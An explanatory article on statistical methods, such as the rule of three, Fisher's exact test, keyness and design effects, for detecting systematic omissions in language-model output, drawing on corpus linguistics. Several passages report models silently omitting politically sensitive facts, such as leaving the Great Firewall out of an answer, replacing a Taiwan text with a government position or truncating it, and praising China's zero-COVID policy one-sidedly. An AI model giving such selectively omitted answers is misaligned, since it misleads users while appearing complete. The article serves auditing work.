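# Detecting systematic omissions in language model outputs from word and topic frequencies

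## What counts as an omission and what a count of zero can show

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly drawing a word or word fragment from probabilities it learned in training. An omission is something missing from the model's output that a stated standard of comparison leads a reader to expect. Omissions are systematic if they recur across samples and prompts more often than chance would explain, whether or not anyone intended them. Researchers who audit models look for systematic omissions mostly by counting. They collect many answers (the target corpus), calculate the share that mention a term, topic or viewpoint (its mention rate), and compare that share with a rate from another source, often a second collection of texts (the reference corpus). The tools come from corpus linguistics, which studies language through word counts in large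 bodies of text, and from the statistics ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked about the Chinese government's censorship of the internet, a model developed in China replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and gives people a clean online space. The reply left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites in China, and other mechanisms of censorship.

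That one answer isn't enough to determine why the firewall is missing. The omission may be due to chance, and another answer to the same question might have mentioned the firewall. The model's training texts may rarely cover the subject, or training may have taught the model to avoid it. The prompt may not have called for the detail, or the answer may have been too short to include it. A filter outside the model may also have replaced a fuller answer before the user saw it.

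Some of these causes overlap. For instance, Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left little material on collective protest on the Chinese-language internet, so a government's policy can leave a model ignorant of a subject even if its developer never instructed it to avoid that subject. Foreign models may pick up the same slant. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

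Comparisons can help narrow down the possible causes of an omission. Pan and Xu asked models the same questions in both languages, reasoning that a gap caused by training texts should depend on the language of the prompt. The language made some difference, but the difference between Chinese and foreign models was much larger. The gap between the two groups of models narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that a general technical weakness is not the whole explanation. However, both tests measured refusal rates, and silent omissions may have different causes.

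*DeepSeek for healthcare* (Anibal, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers from one model, DeepSeek-v3.2-Exp. The first question was whether China's zero-COVID policy violated civil liberties, and the second was about the American response to the pandemic. The model gave a single paragraph praising China's policy, but it set out arguments for both sides on the American response and included court cases. The second answer shows that the model can discuss pandemic rules and civil liberties and has no general habit of short answers. Counts cannot show whether it had learned the relevant facts about China.

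*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that DeepSeek-R1's censorship-like behaviour carries over to models distilled from it (trained on its outputs). A filter on the company's servers would be unlikely to explain this.

### Refusals, silent omissions and intent

A refusal openly declines to answer. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, count three kinds of refusal: error messages, canned replies that recur word for word, and refusals that the model composes itself. A silent omission leaves something out of an answer without any sign that it is missing.

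Refusals are by far the easier of the two to count. Pan and Xu found them with a list of stock phrases and a length limit of 100 characters. With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the time and DeepSeek about 36%, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never did. Counting refusals this way misses the firewall answer. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) excludes omission through selective framing from its scope because such omission does not map onto refusals.

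Some responses fall between a complete answer and a refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models by asking them to repeat a given text. DeepSeek replaced one text about Taiwan with a statement of the Chinese government's position. In other responses, the model offered a "neutral" summary, or agreed to repeat everything and then stopped partway. Because the given text is the standard for comparison, anyone can see what is missing.

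Auditors should remove refusals before computing a mention rate, because the term has no opportunity to appear in a refusal. If 36% of 300 outputs are refusals, any claim about silent omission must be based on the remaining 192 answers.

Refusals can also have different causes. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which measures whether models comply with requests for propaganda-style claims, warns that low compliance can result from harm detection, avoidance of a topic or a provider's filter. To help distinguish these causes, it also tests requests for harmless political claims. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests for China-critical claims and 70% of requests for harmless ones, so its caution was not specific to China.

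Intent is even harder to establish. Noels and colleagues concede that it is "often impossible to assess intentionality" and use the word "censorship" without requiring intent. Serious omissions can also occur when a model isn't avoiding anything. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter describes a study of model recommendations for 100 real medical cases. The models gave responses that could cause serious harm in 23% of the cases, and 76% of those harmful responses were omissions.

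OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare example of a developer publishing the causes of a change in word frequency. From GPT-5.1 onward, the company's models used the word "goblin" increasingly often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training for a "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin" in them. OpenAI retired it in March 2026, and the word became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Based on those shares, the retirement alone would remove about two thirds of the uses without any change to the model. OpenAI also filtered creature words out of training data and gave its coding agent Codex a standing instruction to avoid them. An outsider could not tell from word counts alone how much of the decline came from fewer playful prompts and how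 much from deliberate suppression.

### Where the expected rate comes from

An auditor can't check for omissions directly against the facts, as with false statements, because every answer leaves out nearly everything that could be said. Reiter gives the example of a summary, which should leave out most of its source and is at fault only if it omits key content, so someone has to decide which content is key.

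An auditor can decide what counts as an omission by using an expert's list, a source document, or the outputs of other models. Noels and colleagues use other models, and count an omission when a model fails to report something that 80% of models report about the same person. They admit that a mostly Western panel may overstate the omissions of other models. With a reference corpus, the auditor computes keyness, a measure of how strongly a word's frequency differs between two collections. Each method produces a number, and without that number, the fact that a model never mentions X is not evidence of an omission. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026), a paper on how learners infer that a form is not in use, shows mathematically that a long run of non-use is hard to explain only if we assume the form had a substantial probability of use.

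Answer length affects what a count of zero can show, and Noels and colleagues did not control for it. If a word normally appears once in 10,000 words, its expected count in 300 answers of 200 words each is six, and the probability of seeing none is about 0.2%. If the answers are only 50 words each, the expected count drops to 1.5, and the word will be absent from the whole collection 22% of the time even if the model is not avoiding it.

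### The arithmetic of zero

If a term appears in a fraction *p* of a model's answers and an auditor draws *n* answers independently, the probability that none of them contains the term is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest mention rate still compatible with a count of zero is the *p* that makes this probability 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is a special case of the exact bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, where a count of zero means that no patient had a given side effect. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 answers without a mention, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the mention rate is below 1%.

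A count of zero puts an upper limit on the rate at which a model mentions a term, and it is evidence of an omission only if the expected rate is above that limit. If comparable texts mention the term 2% of the time, a model that mentioned it at the same rate would leave it out of all 150 answers with probability 0.98^150, or about 0.048, just under the customary 5% threshold. If the expected rate is 0.2%, 150 answers without a mention would be an ordinary result.

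| Answers, none with the term | 95% upper bound on mention rate | Probability of this if the true rate is 2% | Probability of this if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 67% | 96% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% | 90% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 74% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2 in a billion | 14% |

People do make this mistake. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), an experiment with rare, randomly scheduled tool failures, the three rarest failure rates yielded no failures in any of 90 cells. Each cell had only 50 trials, and at a failure rate of one in a thousand the formula predicts an empty cell 95% of the time. On a graph, however, the zeros looked like a collapse of the effect. The paper calls this the "empty-tail artifact".

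Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same formula to harmful outputs and asks how much more probable a count of zero is under one hypothesis than under another. The same comparison applies to omissions. If one model mentions a term at the normal rate of 2% and another avoids it, mentioning it at 0.2%, a run of 150 answers without the term is about 15 times as probable from the second model. If both rates are ten times lower, at 0.2% and 0.02%, the ratio falls to 1.3, which is almost no evidence of avoidance.

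A model whose training texts never mentioned the Great Firewall will not mention it, and neither will a model that has learned to omit it. Because both explanations predict the same rate of mentions, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, however many answers the auditor collects. More answers that don't mention the Great Firewall can rule out chance, but distinguishing the two explanations requires a test of whether the model has information about it.

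Kaur adds that a count of zero on one set of prompts, however large, does not set an upper limit on the rate for a different set unless the auditor can link the two. For example, if a model never mentions the firewall in answers to three hundred questions about Chinese cooking, that shows very little about how often it would do so in answers to questions about the internet.

The 95% upper bound is also a poor best estimate of the mention rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later predictions or decisions, and that analysts should include prior knowledge in the estimate. Suppose an auditor expects a mention rate of 2% and gives that expectation the weight of 100 earlier answers, two of which contained the term. If none of 150 new answers mentions it, the estimate is 2 in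 250, or 0.8%. This estimate depends on the chosen weight, but the weight is stated, so others can dispute it. These methods apply to one named term. Estimating the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything absent from a sample, requires a separate estimator.

### Ten thousand terms at once

The 5% threshold applies only if the auditor chose the term before looking at the answers. Auditors of vocabulary often choose terms afterwards, by testing every word in a long list and reporting those that are missing.

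A rare term with an expected count of three in the target corpus has a probability close to *e*^−3, or 0.0498, of a count of zero. Among 10,000 such terms, about 498 will therefore be absent by chance, even if the model avoids nothing. Someone who looks for a theme among those 498 terms will very likely find one.

The crudest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold falls from 5% to 0.0005%, so a count of zero passes only if the expected count was at least 12.2, instead of 3. For a term with an expected mention rate of 2%, the auditor needs 605 answers that don't mention it, instead of 150.

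The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm in the whole list. Many auditors would accept a few false alarms if they knew roughly what share of their findings to distrust. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls that share, called the false-discovery rate. It sorts the tests from the smallest *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) to the largest, and compares the *k*-th *p*-value with a limit of *k* times 5% divided by the number of tests. The last test whose *p*-value is under its limit counts as a finding, and so do all the tests before it.

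Suppose each of the 10,000 terms had an expected count of eight. Three or four would be missing by chance. If 100 were missing, all 100 absences would be significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and none under Bonferroni. With an expected count of three, the absences would be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg only if nearly all the terms were missing, so no correction can make up for a corpus that is too small for the terms in question.

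Either method works only if it covers every test the auditor ran. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies its corrections to all pairwise comparisons, not only the ones a user might be tempted to report.

### A thousand answers from twenty prompts

The formulas so far assume independent answers, but auditors often collect answers by sending the same prompt many times, which takes little effort. Fifty answers to one prompt are good evidence about that prompt but weak evidence about how the model treats a subject across all the ways people might ask about it, because when one answer to a prompt omits the term, other answers to the same prompt tend to omit it too.

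The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this likeness. It is 0 when answers to the same prompt resemble each other no more than answers to different prompts, and 1 when all answers to the same prompt are alike. With *m* answers per prompt, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if the answers were independent. This factor is called the design effect. For 20 prompts with 50 samples each and a correlation of 0.3, it is 15.7, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 64 independent ones. Drawing more samples from the same prompts hardly helps, because, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes, repeated queries on one item can never provide more information than 1/*ρ* independent ones. That limit is 3.3 per prompt here and 67 for all twenty.

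A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. In that paper, models rated the same item ten times, and on one benchmark the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between one and two independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, found a lower correlation of 0.171, but its 8,830 responses were equivalent to only about 1,716 independent ones.

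*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then computing the standard error across those averages. On one reading test, an error estimate that accounted for related questions was three times as large as one that treated the questions as independent. Even with these methods, twenty prompts may be too few, because *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 clusters, below which the usual cluster-corrected standard errors tend to be too small.

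Temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one, also changes mention rates. At temperature zero, a phrase may never appear if there is always a more likely alternative. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because this can also change the average score. In one of his true-or-false examples, the average moves from 2/3 to 3/4 when the temperature goes from 1 to 0.

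The figure of 64 is a rough guide, because the design effect describes variances rather than the chance of a zero count. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own mention rate and those rates vary around a common average. At an average of 2% and a correlation of 0.3, all 50 answers to a prompt omit the term about 86% of the time. The probability that this happens for all twenty prompts is 0.86^20, or about 4.4% using the unrounded figure. The term's absence from all 1,000 answers is therefore about as surprising as its absence from 154 independent answers, and the upper bound on the average mention rate is 1.9%. The rule of three, which treats the 1,000 answers as independent, would give 0.3%.

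When no answer contains the term, the auditor cannot estimate its correlation because the data have no variation. The auditor then has to use a value from similar terms that do appear, or spread the same budget over many more prompts, with one or two answers from each.

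## Verb patterns missing from English corpora

English speakers accept "she told him the answer" and reject "she said him the answer". Linguists call the pattern of a verb followed by two objects the ditransitive. For decades, most of them assumed that a corpus could not show that *say* doesn't fit this pattern, because a sentence missing from a corpus may be impossible or may just not have come up yet.

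Stefanowitsch (2020), in *Corpus linguistics*, takes from McEnery and Wilson's textbook the objection that a sentence's absence from a corpus does not prove it ungrammatical. Their example was "He shines Tony books". They wrote that no finite corpus will contain this sentence, and that a linguist has to ask a native speaker whether it is grammatical.

British speakers use the pattern "it doesn't matter the size of your garden", but the 100-million-word British National Corpus has no instance of it. Stefanowitsch thinks the pattern is too rare to appear there. The corpus also has no example of *croak* meaning "kill", as in "I croaked him", because that usage belongs to the tough talk of crime fiction, which the corpus barely covers. More text of the same kind might include the first pattern but probably not the second.

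### The expected count for *say*

Stefanowitsch published a reply in 2006 and developed it in 2008. He argued that zero is a number like any other, so if linguists can test whether a verb occurs in a pattern more often than expected, they can also test whether a count of zero is lower than expected. He used data from the British part of the International Corpus of English. The table gives his counts, with expected counts in brackets.

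| | Ditransitive | Other patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *say* | 0 (44.5) | 3,333 (3,288.5) | 3,333 |
| Other verbs | 1,824 (1,779.5) | 131,394 (131,438.5) | 133,218 |
| Total | 1,824 | 134,727 | 136,551 |

If the choice of verb had nothing to do with the choice of pattern, *say* would make up the same share of ditransitives as of all verb uses. Under this assumption, its expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by the table total, or 3,333 × 1,824 / 136,551 = 44.5.

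Fisher's exact test gives the probability of finding 0 occurrences of *say* when 44.5 are expected. If 1,824 verbs are drawn at random from the 136,551 without replacement, each draw misses *say* with a probability of about 0.976. The probability that all 1,824 draws miss it is 1.96 × 10^−20, so chance is not a plausible explanation for this absence. (The textbook's running text gives 4.3 × 10^−165, which is the value for *be*.)

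A rare verb can be missing from the ditransitive pattern by chance. About 1.3% of the verb uses in this corpus are ditransitive, so a verb that occurs 50 times has an expected count of 0.67 in the pattern and will be missing from it 51% of the time, even if nothing keeps it out. A verb needs about 223 occurrences before the chance of it being missing falls below 5%. If *shine* is rarer than that, McEnery and Wilson are right about it, at least in this corpus. Stefanowitsch accepts that in such cases nobody can tell an accidental absence from a significant one, but adds that speakers' judgements of rare combinations also vary.

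He also lists the 20 verbs whose absence from the ditransitive is most significant. All 20 have a count of zero, so their *p*-values rank them only by how common each verb is. *Be* comes first because it is the most frequent verb in English, not because it fits the pattern worse than *say*. *Mean* is also on the list, with a *p*-value of about 0.0001, although "I mean you no harm" is ordinary English. If these 20 were the top results from a thousand tests, a Bonferroni correction would remove *mean* and six others.

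The test treats a zero like any other count below expectation, which Stefanowitsch regards as an advantage. If a zero were taken as proof that a combination is impossible, one odd example would refute that conclusion, but a few counterexamples would not refute a finding that the combination is much rarer than expected.

### Missing patterns and speakers' judgements

In 2008 Stefanowitsch reported that his measure correlates with how acceptable people find the missing combinations. He suggested that speakers, like corpus linguists, can learn from absence. In his account, they unconsciously track how often a verb occurs in each pattern, and a common verb comes to sound wrong in a pattern where it never occurs.

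Children need some way of learning this. Robenalt and Goldberg (2015) point out in *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption* that parents care more about what children say than how they say it, so children cannot count on anyone to correct their grammar.

Kligge and Gedik (2026), in *Entrenchment*, call Stefanowitsch's account negative entrenchment and compare it with a rival, statistical pre-emption. Statistical pre-emption holds that "explain me this" sounds wrong because people keep hearing "explain this to me" where they might have heard "explain me this". On this account, the absence of a phrasing matters only if people regularly hear another one in its place.

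The evidence has shifted towards pre-emption. In 2015, Ambridge and colleagues found that people rated misused verbs as less acceptable the more common the verb was, with no significant effect of the rival phrasing. That result fits Stefanowitsch's measure, which also depends only on a verb's frequency once the count is zero. But Robenalt and Goldberg found that frequency predicted the ratings only when a close alternative existed. Their participants objected more to "the magician disappeared the rabbit" than to the same sentence with the rarer verb *vanished*. Kligge and Gedik also describe five artificial-language experiments that Samara and colleagues published in 2024. Adults and children avoided a new form if an established one was available, and otherwise used it freely.

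If the same holds for language models, an auditor should look at what appears in place of the missing item. An answer with a phrase about lawful management where a mention of the Great Firewall would be expected is better evidence of an omission than an answer that never reaches the subject.

### A form with a probability of 10^−187

*Studying negative evidence in Finnish language corpora* (Nikolaev and Bermel, 2023) tries the method on Finnish nouns in the instructive, a rare case that expresses means or manner, as in *käsin*, "by hand". In a corpus of 84.3 million words, the noun *elämä* ("life") occurs 82,208 times but never in the instructive, where its expected count is about 428. By Fisher's exact test, the probability of a zero count is about 2 × 10^−187.

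They then searched a corpus 31 times as large and found two examples. "Woman", which had also been missing, appeared once, "child" 10 times and "car" 26 times. "World" was still missing, and even a corpus of 13.2 billion words contained only one example, in a misspelled compound.

Nikolaev and Bermel conclude that the test is a poor guide to which forms a language lacks. Their conclusion is fair if a tiny *p*-value is taken to mean that a form is impossible. But the test worked well as a check on whether a form is unusually rare. At the rate expected from the smaller corpus, the larger one should contain about 13,000 instructive forms of *elämä*, but it contains two.

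They attribute the shortage to how seldom people need the form. The instructive case expresses manner, so it suits a noun like *tapa* ("way"), which is in the instructive in 7,808 of its 60,658 uses. "Life" rarely serves as an instrument, so speakers rarely have reason to use it in that case.

The zero count for "car" may have been wrong. The noun's instructive form, *autoin*, is spelled the same as the Finnish for "I helped", and the software that labels words in the corpus sometimes mistook the noun for the verb. It's worth checking that a search could have found an item before explaining its absence.

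Nikolaev and Bermel also compared the *p*-values with acceptability. Three doctoral students in linguistics rated the newly found sentences from 0 to 3. "Woman" had the smallest *p*-value, but "world" got the lowest rating, and the rank correlation between *p*-value and rating across the five nouns is only 0.3. Ranking the nouns by their number of examples in the larger corpus gives exactly the same order as the ratings. However, each noun was scored by its best sentence, so nouns with more sentences had more chances of a high score. Five nouns and three raters are too few to overturn the 2008 correlation, but the results don't support treating a smaller *p*-value as a sign of a worse form.

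### Words do not combine independently

The expected count of 44.5 assumes that verbs and patterns combine independently, which they never do. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argues that people choose words for a purpose, so enough data will always show that the assumption is false. He compares this to asking whether shoppers who buy cat food are more or less likely to buy shoe polish. A thousand shopping trips would show no connection, but a billion probably would, because some slight link through weather, income or the day of the week is bound to exist. That link wouldn't be interesting.

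He demonstrated the problem by randomly splitting 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two halves, so any differences between the halves were arbitrary. If words were independent, his measure of discrepancy would have averaged 0.5 per word. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 even for the rarest group. Words cluster because each text has its own subject and style, just as answers to the same prompt resemble each other.

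Even with a lot of clustering, a zero count for *say* would be unlikely. Suppose, as a rough guide, that clustering cut the effective size of the corpus to a tenth. The probability of a zero would rise from 10^−20 to about 1%. For *put*, the last of the 20 verbs on Stefanowitsch's list, it would rise from 0.1% to 50%.

Even with a larger sample, the expected count depends on the baseline. The average of 1.3% includes verbs such as *go* and *come*, which do not normally take two objects, as well as *give*, which very often does. In an earlier count from the same corpus, *tell* was ditransitive in 128 of its 788 uses, or 16%. If *say* behaved like *tell*, its expected count of ditransitive uses would be about 540. The zero for *say* is significant with either baseline, but for a less common verb, the choice of baseline could determine whether a zero is significant.

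Kilgarriff recommends collecting more data and looking at relative frequencies. He cites work on software that learns which patterns each verb allows, where a simple relative-frequency cut-off did better than two significance tests. Koplenig (2019) argues that corpus linguists should give up significance tests altogether, because corpora do not meet the conditions for drawing conclusions about a language from a sample.

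Raw frequencies are of little use for studying absences, because every missing verb has a frequency of zero. The linguist Joan Bybee has advocated raw frequencies and percentages over statistical measures of association, a position Gries (2012) disputes in *Frequencies, probabilities, and association measures in usage-/exemplar-based linguistics*. A sensible compromise is to report how large the shortfall could be. By the rule of three, *say* is ditransitive in less than 0.09% of its uses, compared with 1.3% for verbs in general. Clustering would loosen that bound, but the bound, unlike a *p*-value, doesn't make a trivial difference look impressive as the sample grows.

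None of this explains why *say* avoids the pattern. Stefanowitsch concedes the point and replies that a native speaker's judgement wouldn't explain it either.

### Absences that need a second corpus

The same kind of table works for a model's answers. Suppose an auditor asks a model how ten governments regulate the internet and collects 200 answers about each. The word "censorship" appears in 100 of the 2,000 answers, but in none of those about China. The expected count for China is 100 × 200 / 2,000, or 10. If the answers were independent, Fisher's exact test would give a probability of about 1 in 50,000 for a count of zero. The auditor needs no outside texts, and the other 1,800 answers show that the model can use the word.

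The method fails if the model never uses the word, because the row total is then zero and so is the expected count for every subject. Stefanowitsch could test *say* only because it occurs 3,333 times in other patterns. To detect a word missing from every answer, the auditor has to get the expected rate from another source.

Alan Partington argued in 2014 for using corpora to study absences, and comparison between texts was central to his argument. An item may be missing from one set of texts and present in another, or missing from only one part of a corpus. He separated absences that a researcher already suspects, and can search for, from those found by chance during other work. He also distinguished complete absence from relative absence, where an item is present but scarce. *Absence revisited. In search of climate-related human mobility across time and space* (Bevitori and Johnson, 2024)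 draws on this work to discuss the problems of method and interpretation that absences raise in texts about migration and climate change.

Later research extended the argument to a writer's deliberate omissions. In his novel *Living* (1929), Henry Green left out many determiners, mainly *the*, where standard English requires them. Keyness analysis can help measure this omission by comparing the novel with other texts. But the same shortage of *the* could occur in a telegram, where each word costs money, or in an essay by an English learner.

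## Words that models underuse in scientific writing

Language models use *the* less than most writers do. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic revise 2,000 scientific abstracts from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Most of the models used *the* and *of* less often than the original abstracts did, and both words have since become rarer in the abstracts that researchers post online.

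The test that finds a shortage of *the* can find a shortage of any word, including words that, unlike *the*, could point to an avoided subject. Scientific abstracts are a good place to try it because researchers wrote millions of them before language models were in common use.

### Computing keyness

*Analysing keyword lists*, by Rayson and Potts, describes the usual procedure, which starts with a program splitting both corpora into words (tokenising). This step alone can create false omissions. If the program splits text only at spaces, "decision-making" and "decision making" become different items, so a word can seem to be missing when the model has only hyphenated it differently. Changing everything to lower case merges "Polish" with "polish".

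The program then counts each word in both corpora. An auditor looking for omissions needs a list of all words that occur in either corpus. Wulff and Gries (2024), in *CLLT 'versus' Corpora and IJCL*, mention that analysts sometimes compute keyness only for words in the target corpus, which excludes any word that never occurs there.

Next come the expected counts, calculated in the same way as for *say*. If a word occurs *a* times in a target corpus of *c* words and *b* times in a reference corpus of *d* words, they are *E*₁ = *c*(*a* + *b*)/(*c* + *d*) in the target corpus and *E*₂ = *d*(*a* + *b*)/(*c* + *d*) in the reference corpus. The log-likelihood statistic, *G*², measures how far the real counts are from these:

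*G*² = 2 × (*a* ln(*a*/*E*₁) + *b* ln(*b*/*E*₂))

If *a* is zero, the first term is zero too. By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if *G*² is above 3.84, and at the 0.01% level if it is above 15.13.

Suppose people use a word 20 times in a million words and a model never uses it in a million words. The expected count is 10 in each corpus, so *G*² is 2 × 20 × ln(20/10), or 27.7. If the model's corpus has only 100,000 words, *G*² drops to 3.81, just under the threshold.

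| | Model corpus of 1,000,000 words | Model corpus of 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Count in model corpus | 0 | 0 |
| Count in reference corpus of 1,000,000 words | 20 | 20 |
| Expected counts (model, reference) | 10, 10 | 1.8, 18.2 |
| *G*² | 27.7 | 3.81 |
| Exact probability of the zero | 1 in a million | 15% |
| Log ratio, with 0.5 added to each count | −5.4 | −2.0 |

If the word is equally common in both corpora and the smaller one has 100,000 words, each of the 20 occurrences has a 10 in 11 chance of being in the larger one, so the probability that all 20 are there is (10/11)^20, or 15%. For a count of zero, *G*² is −2 times the natural logarithm of this probability. A zero that just reaches the 3.84 threshold would therefore happen by chance about 15% of the time, not 5%, because the threshold comes from an approximation that is inaccurate when expected counts are so small. To keep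 the risk at 5%, an auditor should require a *G*² of 5.99 for a zero. With this word and this reference corpus, that takes about 162,000 words of model output, or 810 answers of 200 words each.

*G*² also grows with the amount of text, so it is a poor guide to the size of a difference. In one of Rayson and Potts's examples, a word occurs 100 times in one corpus of 10,000 words and 50 times in another, which gives a *G*² of 16.99. Counts of 1,000 and 824 in two corpora of 100,000 words give almost the same value, 17.01. The log ratio, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two relative frequencies, is 1 in the first case but only 0.28 in the second. A word that a model uses half as often as people do has a log ratio of −1.

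When a word's count in the model corpus is zero, the log ratio is minus infinity. The usual workaround, mentioned in *Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023), is to add a small imaginary count to each corpus. Adding half an occurrence, as in the table, gives −5.4 for the large model corpus but −2.0 for the small one, although the model never used the word in either. The values differ only because half an occurrence is a much higher rate in a small corpus.

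An upper bound is more informative. If a model never uses the word in a million words of output, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 uses per million, or 15% of the human rate of 20 per million. If the output is only 100,000 words long, the bound is 30 per million, which is above the human rate, so there is no good evidence of a shortage.

Finally, the program sorts the words by keyness, with the words that the model overuses at the positive end of the list and those it may be omitting at the negative end. Rayson and Potts treat such a list as a starting point for closer reading.

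### From "delve" to *use*, *good* and *then*

Early research on the vocabulary of models mostly focused on words that models overuse. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in the biomedical database PubMed for words that had become more common between 2020 and 2024. They found about 7,300 significant increases. After excluding words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", they kept the 50 with the largest increases.

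Separately, they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in the new abstracts than in the originals, including "delves" and "underscores".

This design works for detecting overuse, but its negative keywords would be misleading. The model wrote each abstract from a summary a couple of sentences long, so any detail left out of the summary would be missing from the abstract, even if the model avoided nothing. ChatGPT also returned no abstract in 47 cases, which Juzek and Ward attribute to sensitive topics. If the original abstracts for these cases stay in the reference corpus, their vocabulary will also look underused.

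Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024, roughly 100 million words in each group. Of the 71,993 words they tested, 9,353 changed significantly in frequency (*G*² > 15.13), and 45% of those became rarer. *Use*, *good* and *then* were among the words that fell most, while *utilize*, *comprehensive* and *subsequently* rose. They tested only words that occur in both periods, so their results exclude any word that disappeared completely.

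*Embedding*, a technical term, also fell sharply as the field moved on to newer methods. To separate style from subject, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022, using ten prompts that colleagues and students said they used for their own writing. Each rewrite kept the subject of its original. Almost all the words whose frequency changed most in both the papers and the rewrites were general vocabulary, so models contributed a lot to the decline of words like *good*, while *embedding* declined because research topics changed.

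The study has no comparison with human editors. An editor given the same request might also replace *good* and *use*, so some of these changes may come from polishing in general rather than from anything specific to models.

The rewrites are still better evidence than the published papers, because published text mixes the effects of models with those of new topics, new authors and writers who copy or avoid a model's style. Stopwords, very common words such as *the* and *of*, became rarer in the rewrites, but in the papers they became more common after the release of ChatGPT. Geng and colleagues found the opposite trend for *the* and *of* in published abstracts.

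Miletić and Falk found that dates were more common in the human passages, and they explain that models often remove references to other work when improving a text. This finding matters more than a shortage of *good*, but a keyword list might easily miss it. Deleting a reference removes a name and a year, and most names are too rare for their absence to be statistically significant.

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with rare words in general. The researchers had Llama 3 rewrite eight collections of human texts, ranked the words in each version by frequency, and measured how fast frequency falls with rank. Beyond the 2,000 most common words, frequency fell faster in the model's version of every collection. For academic papers, the paper's figures imply that a word ranked 20,000th is about 53 times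 rarer than one ranked 2,000th in the human texts, and about 62 times rarer in the rewrites. This shortage is spread over thousands of rare words, few of which would pass a statistical test individually.

### Preferences that newer models have dropped

A list of the words a model overuses and underuses goes out of date quickly. Geng and colleagues found that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Most of the models they tested used "furthermore" often, but GPT-5 nano did not. In published abstracts, the frequency of "furthermore" rose sharply and then returned almost to its earlier trend.

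The word "together" became much rarer in published abstracts and then quickly more common. Geng and colleagues attribute this to older models underusing the word and newer ones overusing it. An auditor who tested only an older model would have called "together" a negative keyword, which would not have held for newer models. The newest model in the study dates from December 2025, so the study's results may already be out of date.

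*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tracks changes in word use in four collections of papers. The trend for "moreover" turned downward in all four, by between 0.59 and 1.54 standard deviations a year. "Taken together" rose relative to its earlier trend in papers on AI and statistics but fell in medical preprints, so the same phrase can seem overused in one scientific field and underused in another.

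Geng and colleagues give a formula that helps explain why these changes are hard to interpret. If a model writes a share *η* of published abstracts, a word's frequency relative to its expected human level is roughly (1 − *η*) + *η* × *r*, where *r* is the model's rate divided by the human rate. If a model uses a word half as often as people do and writes 30% of abstracts, the word's overall frequency falls to 85% of its expected human level. If a second model also writes 30% of abstracts but uses the word one and a half times as often as people do, the two effects cancel and the overall frequency stays at the human level.

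### What preference training adds

Juzek and Ward (2024) found no sign that the overused words were common in likely training texts or in any particular variety of English. They suspected that the overuse came from preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters like better.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, a base version and one with preference training. Each version received the first half of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and generated a continuation. The trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and all but one of those words were also more common in its continuations than in the real second halves. It used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version.

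That is an increase of more than 8,000%, but 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the base version's whole output, so the percentage is very unstable. The two versions also differ in other ways, including instruction-following and safety training, though Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that these cause overuse.

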